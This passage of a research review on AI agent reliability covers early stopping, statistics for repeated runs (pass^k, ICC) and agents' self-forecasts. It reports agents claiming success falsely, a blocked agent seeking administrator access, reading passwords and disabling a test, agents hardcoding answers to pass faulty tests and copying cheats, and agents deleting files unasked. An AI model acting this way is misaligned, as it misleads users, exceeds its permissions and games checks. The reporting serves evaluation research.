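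Agents that stop early often report success. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion. In 233 of them, or 32%, the agent had not reached all the required outcomes. A higher action limit wouldn't help much, since all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before reaching the limit.

The harness can instead require the agent to pass a check before it finishes. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents partway through unfinished tasks and compared two stopping rules. Of 66 runs, 40 ended too early under the ordinary rule, and none did under a rule that required evidence of completion. Such a rule can also keep an agent working after it has finished the task, and the paper notes that the improvement involved a trade-off.

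In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) measured how much completion checks help small models that run on a personal computer. Their harness checks the working directory, for example for a required file, and rejects a claim of completion if the check fails. Disabling five of the harness's six interventions lowered the average score on 18 tasks by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the agent the same instruction in the prompt did not restore the score.

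### Working around an obstacle

An agent that can't finish and has no acceptable way to stop may try something its user never wanted. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, created such situations by blocking part of the environment in solvable programming tasks. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that only the system administrator could change. By step 5, the model had failed to make the edit, seen who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It then retried the edit, tried to gain administrator access and read protected passwords, edited a throwaway copy of the code and disabled the failing test. It stopped only after using all 80 steps.

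One study covered 19,371 runs across eight model configurations. For each type of obstacle, it defined in advance what an agent had to observe before it had enough evidence that it needed help. When only outside help could solve the problem, agents collected this evidence in 98.6% of runs, usually within the first ten steps, but in 33.5% they still used up their budget.

Unsafe requests, such as guessing a password or removing a test, were much rarer. They followed sufficient evidence in 3.89% of runs with the basic tools. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after that point, but this is not very surprising, because most of a long blocked run comes after the first ten steps.

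Giving agents a tool to ask a human for help, and instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also cut unsafe requests after sufficient evidence to 0.68%. The effect was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. The tool also led some agents to ask for help with faults that a retry would have cleared.

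Agents sometimes take unauthorized actions even when nothing blocks their task. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents given the same request to tidy up a project deleted an old settings file that the user had not asked them to remove. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it searched for situations that provoke them, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) emphasizes that a test of the final result can miss such actions.

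### Passing a check without doing the task

When a check decides whether work is finished, an agent may aim to pass the check instead of doing the work. The coding agents described earlier did this when they passed tests by copying official fixes from a project's history. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study a form of cheating that is easier to isolate.

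Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Suppose a function should return 9 for the input 3, but the test expects 10. An agent could cheat by writing a correct function and adding a line that returns 10 whenever the input is 3. The instructions forbade this and told agents to write ABORT and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

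Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could read a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The harness labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to the statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that statement in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

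Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were live teams, so one group may have faced problems that were easier to cheat on. Experiments with planted cheats avoid this weakness. When the file contained one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it contained none. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

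Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to remove rejected cheats from the shared file.

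Warnings worked better when they came before the cheat was accepted. After an honest agent's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one that had already been accepted.

The spread of cheating also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

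The harness rewarded what the instructions prohibited, labelling an agent that obeyed the rule "rejected" and one that broke it "accepted". Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. In the example above, those tests would have to include the input 3 with the correct answer, because the cheating function is right for every other input. Agents also need a way to report a faulty test without the report counting as a failure.

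A cheat can also spread outside such experiments when a checker accepts it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by changing the meaning of the theorem's symbols. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick.

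### Frequency in everyday work

Benchmarks often select for difficult or unusual situations, so the problem rates they report may not apply elsewhere. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,920 sessions in which engineers at Meta used a coding agent over five weeks. A language model classified the sessions and found problems in 29%. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of sessions, repeatedly misused tools in 14.0%, made unrequested changes in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. The study required its classifiers to be right at least 80% of the time when they flagged a problem, so some of these cases are false alarms, and the classifiers will have missed other problems. The study didn't count early stopping or gaming of checks as separate categories.

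A newer or stronger model doesn't necessarily improve on every kind of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but looped more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

Nanda and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second model periodically read the run and, if it found a problem, added advice to the agent's context. Agents recovered in 91% of the sessions that received advice once, but many might have recovered without it. Comparisons with and without advice showed a much smaller benefit. In a randomized comparison, the second model found problems in 15.1% of its checks when it gave advice and 18.6% when it gave none. In a separate 15-day trial, advice reduced token use by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%.

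### Whether "emergent" explains anything

Sceptics can object that "emergent" only names behaviour that nobody has yet traced to the model's training or prompt, and several of these cases support them. Vaid writes that cheating emerged spontaneously in the first round, but one sentence in the instructions accounts for most of it. Deleting a record makes an agent repeat itself, and training can remove most of the loops. Chen, Zhao and colleagues blame workarounds on training that rewards finishing the task. They didn't test this by training a model differently, but their help tool changed the behaviour of several models without retraining, so an agent's options are also part of the cause.

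The objection is right that the word explains nothing. As defined here, it means only that the harness's rules don't state the behaviour, which may still have a cause. This is useful to know because a developer can't rule out such behaviour by checking the program. Someone has to watch the agent run, and do so again after any change to the prompt, the summaries or the acceptance rule.

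## Measuring consistency with repeated runs

A single run can show that an agent is able to do a task, but not how often it will succeed. To estimate that, a tester runs the agent several times on each task and counts the successes. The counts give estimates of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. The tester also needs to know how far off these estimates could be and whether they apply to other tasks.

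### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of a task, and the tester wants to know how often three runs would all succeed. Three runs picked at random from the ten are a fair sample of three runs. The chance that all three are successes is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or 0.292. The chance that all three are failures is 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or 0.008, so the chance of at least one success is 0.992. For c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues give the general formulas:

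```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, and one contains only failures.

Cubing the observed success rate, which here gives 0.7³, or 0.343, overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky count raises the cube more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. On a task that an agent solves half the time, the true pass^3 is 0.125, but cubing the observed rate from five runs gives 0.2 on average. Calculating pass@k directly from the observed rate gives values that are too low on average, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms this bias in simulations.

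The unbiased formula gives a pass^k of zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks with 20 runs each, uses the biased method. But the biased method can make an agent look much more reliable than it is. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, but the biased estimate from 20 runs averages 26%. The unbiased estimate from the same 20 runs would be either 0 or 1, which is useless for a single task, but the errors cancel when averaged over many tasks.

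A tester has to cube each task's success rate before averaging across tasks. Suppose two agents both average 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass^3 is 0.5. The other solves every task half the time, so its pass^3 is 0.125. Cubing the overall average would give 0.125 for both. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a less extreme example, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 35%, which cubed is 0.043, but its pass^3 is 0.134.

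### The same tasks again, or new tasks

The result of a test can be uncertain in two ways. If the tester reran the same tasks, the score would change because the agent doesn't always do the same thing. If the tester used new tasks of the same kind, the score would also change because some tasks are harder than others. For a benchmark with M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu's analysis gives:

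```
variance if the same tasks are rerun = w / (M × N)
variance if the tasks are new        = (τ² + w / N) / M
```

Here w is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, and τ² is the variance of p between tasks. The square root of either result is the standard error, and about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the two agents that average 50% have these standard errors, in percentage points:

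| Agent | Runs per task | Same tasks rerun | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Always solves the same half | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Solves any task half the time | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Solves any task half the time | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Extra runs of the first agent waste money because the tester already knows what the results will be. Real agents fall in between, so more runs help up to a point, after which only adding more tasks helps.

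Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, work out how to divide a fixed number of runs between tasks and repeats. If tasks differ from one another five times as much as reruns do, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports 468 paired comparisons, 13 on each of 36 tasks. Because repeats of the same task gave similar results, the 468 comparisons provided only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the measure.

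Treating every run as independent makes an estimate look far too precise. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a formula that does this. They ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 53 GAIA questions, and it answered correctly in 22.7% of runs. Their formula gives a margin of error of ±1.4 percentage points for this result, but they report ±8.7 points, which correctly accounts for there being only 53 questions.

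The calculation for new tasks also assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of the work the agent will do. Benchmark designers choose tasks deliberately, and as Milletarì and Kundu point out, more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The formula doesn't account for runs that fail for a shared reason. If a tester starts all five runs in the same hour and a website the agent needs is down, the five failures provide little more information than one would.

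A perfect record on a few runs is also weak evidence of consistency. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will succeed five times in a row about a third of the time.

### Comparing two agents

A comparison between two agents is more precise if both attempt the same tasks, because a hard task then lowers both scores. If each agent attempts each task once, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails provide evidence about which is better.

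If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. If there are six disagreements and all favor the same agent, that probability is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With five out of five, it is about 6%, so fewer than six disagreements can never give a significant result.

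Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. Liu and Han calculated it for their comparison of harnesses, in which two runs disagreed on about 14% of tasks. With 45 tasks, that is about six disagreements. The test would then detect a true difference of 12.9 points only half the time, and even the largest difference possible at that disagreement rate only 62% of the time. With about 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of roughly 5 points 80% of the time.

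An approximate formula shows where such figures come from:

```
smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n
```

This is the smallest difference that a test with n tasks detects 80% of the time, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two agents' scores on a task. If the agents disagree on 14% of tasks, s is about 0.37, and a test with 447 tasks can detect a difference of 5.0 points. The exact test gives 5.2 points. If two agents that each solve about 75% of tasks were tested on separate sets of 447 tasks, they would have to differ by about 8 points. Testing both agents on the same tasks helps most when they rarely disagree. Two runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash disagreed on only about 7% of tasks, so the same benchmark could detect a difference of 3.7 points.

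Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many tasks. Comparing many agents at once also requires a stricter test, because some pairs will differ by chance, and this makes real differences harder to detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) corrected for 78 comparisons, which raised the 2.80 in the formula to as much as 4.26. This increased the smallest detectable difference by up to about half.

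If each agent has several runs per task, the tester should average the runs of each task before comparing agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on the same 500 tasks takes nine runs per agent. This calculation covers only the variation between reruns, so a difference found with nine runs could still disappear on another set of tasks.

### Intraclass correlation

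Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting a single number for consistency next to accuracy. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes from medical and psychological research, where it measures how well repeated measurements of the same person agree. For agents, it is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

```
ICC = τ² / (τ² + w)
```

An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has an ICC of 1, while one that solves each task half the time has an ICC of 0. In the paper's main example, two agents have the same 73% accuracy but ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Since pass^2 is the square of the average plus τ², the first agent would succeed twice in a row on 66% of tasks and the second on 59%.

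The researchers ran two agents with web search 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions. The table adds w, the variation between reruns, calculated from their figures.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | ICC | w | GPT-5 accuracy | ICC | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

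At level 3, GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time. Its results varied less between reruns than at the other levels, but they also hardly differed from question to question, which lowered the ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues call its single-run results at this level essentially unreliable, because 70% of the variation came from reruns. ICCs are therefore hard to compare between sets of tasks of different difficulty.

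The paper also advises developers to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, but one of its results shows why this can be bad advice. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining several documents, GPT-5 had higher accuracy than GPT-4o with search (77.3% versus 63.5%) but a lower ICC (0.50 versus 0.74). GPT-5 really was less consistent, yet it would succeed twice in a row on more of the questions, about 68% versus 58%. For someone who needs repeated success, pass^k is a better basis for choosing between agents.

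The researchers recommend 8 to 16 runs per question, or at least 32 on hard ones, because their estimates of the intraclass correlation (ICC) fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on level 1, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. Most of that fall probably comes from their formula, which counts the noise left in each question's average as a difference between questions. With two runs, this error alone would raise an ICC of 0.56 to about 0.64. Subtracting the noise would reduce the number of runs needed.

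### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran the broadest study of these questions, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because another group had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it and ran reasoning models at their providers' default settings.

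The main scores, slightly simplified, all run from 0 to 1:

```
outcome    = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
path       = 1 − average distance between two runs of a task
cost       = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)
robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, at most 1
safety     = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity
```

In the first line, p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. If all five succeed or all five fail, the task scores 1. A split of four to one scores 0.36, and three to two scores 0.04.

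The path score averages two similarity scores, one based on how often each type of action occurs and the other on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose one run consists of search, open, search, answer, and another of search, search, open, answer. Both runs contain each action the same number of times, so the agent scores 1 on frequency. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the agent scores 0.5 on order.

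To measure how consistently an agent uses resources, the researchers compare successful runs on measures such as money, time and the number of calls. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

The consistency score is the average of the scores for outcome, path and cost consistency. Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, with safety kept separate.

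Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over the two years of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, whereas an agent answering a GAIA question can go anywhere on the web.

Consistency improved least, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. The agents mostly chose the same types of action across runs but in different orders, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

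Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but not clearly more consistent on τ-bench. They ran at their default settings while the others ran at temperature 0, so random sampling may explain some of their variation.

Each agent also rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models and was best in Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, all agents remained overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement.

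Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved from a low level on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. For most models, discarding the runs with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than discarding runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. An agent's average confidence may therefore roughly match its success rate even if its confidence in individual runs is a poor guide to which ones failed.

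Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity.

### How difficulty affects consistency

The researchers used GAIA's three difficulty levels to check whether agents are less consistent on harder tasks. Outcome consistency mostly rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. Where it rose, this was probably because the agent failed hard tasks every time. One might instead expect the middle level to be the least consistent, since an agent always solves easy tasks and always fails impossible ones.

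On hard tasks, costs became less predictable for most models, and the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took many more actions. Calibration and discrimination got slightly worse on average, though models differed considerably. Robustness had no clear relationship with difficulty.

### Rewording, faults and changed formats

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues repeated the tasks with three kinds of changes. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each request with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They made tool calls fail at random. They also changed the format of the data, for example by renaming `flight_number` to `flightNumber` or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

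Most agents handled faults and new formats well but varied widely in how well they handled reworded requests, particularly on GAIA. The paper calls it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical failures but have trouble with rephrased requests.

The faults may have been too rare. The researchers set 20% of calls to fail, but their published code retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About a tenth of the faults would get past all three retries. If the tests ran this way, an agent would have received an error on about 2% of its calls, and an agent making 20 calls would have received none in most runs.

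Rewording is hard to test because it can change the task. In the paper's GAIA example, the agent must originally find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one of the reworded versions, it must find the population of Paris, so it no longer has to identify the country and its capital. Such changes could raise or lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to style.

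Larger changes to an agent's environment can lower its accuracy much more. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5-mini and OpenHands with Kimi K2. On BFCL, which tests function calling, switching the required format from JSON to XML cut OpenHands' accuracy to 0.1% because the model kept writing invalid XML. On SWE-bench Verified, moving the problem description from the prompt to an issue tracker that the agent had to query cut OpenHands' accuracy to about 25%, though with a standard error of 16.5 points. Paraphrasing had a much milder effect on both agents.

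These results don't contradict the Princeton study, which used gentler changes and different models. But they mean that a high robustness score applies only to the changes tested. A company that plans to move its agent to a new database would learn more from testing that move than from any general score.

### Testing the scores

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency because its result is the same every time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard for the study, lists an agent with 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency score of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Outcome consistency therefore means little without accuracy, whereas pass^k combines the two.

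The formula also flatters inconsistent agents. A task that an agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. They will split three to two 62.5% of the time, four to one 31.25% and five to none 6.25%, so the average score is 0.04 × 0.625 + 0.36 × 0.3125 + 1 × 0.0625 = 0.2. A simple correction for N runs per task removes this bias:

```
corrected score = (N × score − 1) / (N − 1)
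```

With five runs, a score of 0.20 becomes 0, 0.55 becomes 0.44, and 0.80 becomes 0.75. These adjusted scores mean that two runs of the same task would have the same outcome about 72% of the time for the agent that originally scored 0.55 and 88% of the time for the agent that scored 0.80.

An earlier version of the paper had the opposite problem. An error in the formula gave every task without a unanimous result a score of 0, and the researchers fixed it after several readers pointed it out. They say the new formula is meant to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate what would happen in further runs. Most readers will want that estimate, though, and the correction matters for it.

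The robustness formula is biased in the other direction. Even if rewording has no effect, accuracy will come out slightly higher or lower by chance. The formula lowers the score when accuracy falls but caps it at 1 when accuracy rises, so a perfectly robust agent scores below 1 on average. The formula also compares only overall accuracy, so an agent would score 1 even if rewording made it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

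The safety score can be the same for an agent with many minor violations and one with a few severe ones. GPT-4o rates the severity of violations, with low counting as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. According to the dashboard's severity scores, the average violation is above medium severity for nine of the 15 agents, which is less reassuring than the paper's description.

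These problems also affect the main finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness, so a third of the reliability score has little room to rise, and weak agents score well for failing consistently. On this scale, reliability would rise more slowly than accuracy even if agents had become much more dependable. Outcome consistency is more direct evidence, and it does show that agents with high accuracy still give mixed results on many tasks.

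The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks. For an agent with accuracy near 50%, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on new tasks could be as high as 10 points, no matter how many times the researchers ran each task. The researchers used only one harness per benchmark, so other harnesses might produce different profiles.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The study therefore doesn't measure the consistency of models released since May 2026.

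All of these measures depend on what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact system in question. They would count it as a success when an agent detects that it lacks the information to continue and hands the task to a person. Most benchmarks would count this as a failure, so an agent that hands over such tasks can get the same pass^k as one that invents the missing information. Pan and colleagues also want developers to retest the affected parts after any change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

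### When a different path matters

Two runs can take different paths without harm. A programmer who asks for input checks on a login form will rarely care whether the agent edits the web page or the server code first. Variety is even useful if someone can choose among the results. Rabanser and colleagues give brainstorming as an example of a task where perfect consistency would be a fault, and they suggest leaving path consistency out of the overall score where exploration is welcome.

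The order of steps matters when one step makes another safe. For example, an agent should check a customer's identity before revealing account details, and ask for confirmation before booking. An agent's actions also take longer to audit when their order changes from run to run.

The path scores don't distinguish between these cases, so swapping two searches lowers a score as much as booking first and asking afterwards. The scores also compare only the types of action, not their details, so an agent that uses the same sequence of tools but books a different flight each time gets a perfect path score.

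Raj and colleagues try to use timing to separate harmless differences between runs from serious ones. They argue that an agent may reasonably explore in different ways at the start but should have settled on a plan by the end. When they gave late steps more weight, Codex's order score on the issue-tracker version of SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so its runs differed mostly at the beginning. OpenHands's score on a set of data-processing tasks fell from 0.43 to 0.36, which points to differences near the end. Timing is only a rough guide, though. If an airline agent searches from the wrong airport in its first step, every later step may be wrong too.

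### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy as long as agents fail some tasks, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their owners can route the failing tasks elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, since it would solve every task consistently and could state 100% confidence and always be right. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

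The objection is partly right, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At an average accuracy of 50%, the true outcome score can be anything from 0 to 1, while at 95% it can't fall below 0.81. On the dashboard, two agents with similar accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% have outcome scores of 0.55 and 0.67.

Even among agents with a 95% average success rate, consistency can vary enough to matter to anyone who needs the same task done correctly many times. An agent that always fails the same 5% of tasks and always passes the rest has a pass^10 of 0.95, while one with a 5% chance of failing each run of every task has a pass^10 of 0.60.

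## Forecasting an agent's success and cost

Repeated runs show how reliable an agent is on the tasks tested, but a user with a new task needs a forecast of whether the agent will succeed and what the attempt will cost. This forecast can come from the agent itself or from a separate predictor that uses information about the agent and the task. A forecast can help the user decide before the run whether to start it, during the run whether to continue, and afterwards whether to trust the result.

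### Scoring a forecast

An agent that states 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and solves nine is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which task it failed. If another agent states 100% confidence on the nine tasks it solves and 80% on the one it fails, it is overconfident, but a user who checks only its least confident answer will find the mistake.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

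Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. It groups forecasts of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination:

```
Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²
```

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better.

| Confidence stated | Average | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
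|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten tasks | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| 100% on nine successes, 80% on the failure | 98% | 0.08 | 1 | 0.064 |

If an agent succeeds at rate r, a forecaster who predicts r every time gets a Brier score of r(1 − r). Forecasts with a higher score are less accurate than always predicting the average success rate.

### Agents' confidence in their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models forecast their own success on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model made each forecast. It could read the project's files but not run or change anything. Before the run it saw only the task, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In one version, it was prompted to look for bugs before judging the patch. The table gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in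 brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast was at least 20 points too high. Always forecasting each model's true success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The agents' own forecasts did worse, with best scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

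All three models ranked tasks by likely success slightly better before the run than in an ordinary review afterwards, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, a patch that failed had made a one-line change to add a field to a list. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code still dropped the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

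However, prompting GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its confidence about as much on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). Recalibration, which uses past results to convert stated confidence into a more realistic probability, cut the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But it doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the corrected forecasts are probably close to 35%, which is accurate on average but of little use for choosing which patches to check.

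The agents also made forecasts a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. Before, during and after each run, the agents stated which requirements they expected to meet or had met, and how confident they were. All eight were more accurate after the run than before, but they still overestimated what they had completed. In one run, the agent dropped a piece of bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, although it was visible on the floor.

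Forecasts made before the run had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87, much higher than in the coding study. The tasks ranged from single gestures to chores with several stages, so an agent could score well just by being less confident about the chores.

An agent's confidence at the end of a run can predict fairly well whether it succeeded. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. The AUROC of the final confidence averaged 0.85. Halfway through the run, none of the measures they compared, including several based on token probabilities, averaged more than 0.60.

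They attribute the difference to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence halfway through a run often concerns a line of search that the agent is about to abandon. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switch direction less often, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

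Research questions may also be easier to judge at the end than patches, because an agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question but can't see the tests a patch has to pass. These agents were good at telling successful runs from failed ones, but they were overconfident. Their final confidence averaged 65%, while about 31% of the runs succeeded.

Training may improve early forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent's confidence at each step with a proper scoring rule. Such rules, which include the Brier score, give the best expected score for reporting an honest probability. The training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome.

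### Forecasting the remaining budget

Agents tend to underestimate their token use before they start. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether they correct these underestimates during a run. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one up to every turn except the last. At each of these points, they added a summary of the resources used so far and asked the same model how much more the task would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper limit, or answer "impossible" if it thought the run could no longer succeed within the budget. Asking these questions during the live run would have increased the resource use that the model was trying to predict.

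For successful runs, an interval that contained the actual remaining amount received this score, with a minimum of 0:

```
score = 1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / actual remaining amount
```

If 1,000 tokens remained, an interval of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6. An interval of 700 to 900 would score 0 because it misses the true value, and 0 to 2,000 would score 0 because it is too wide.

Five models made forecasts in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching (Search-R1), software repairs from SWE-bench, and a simulated distribution business (Warehouse). In Warehouse, the agent had to reach a cash target within limits on time, storage and spending.

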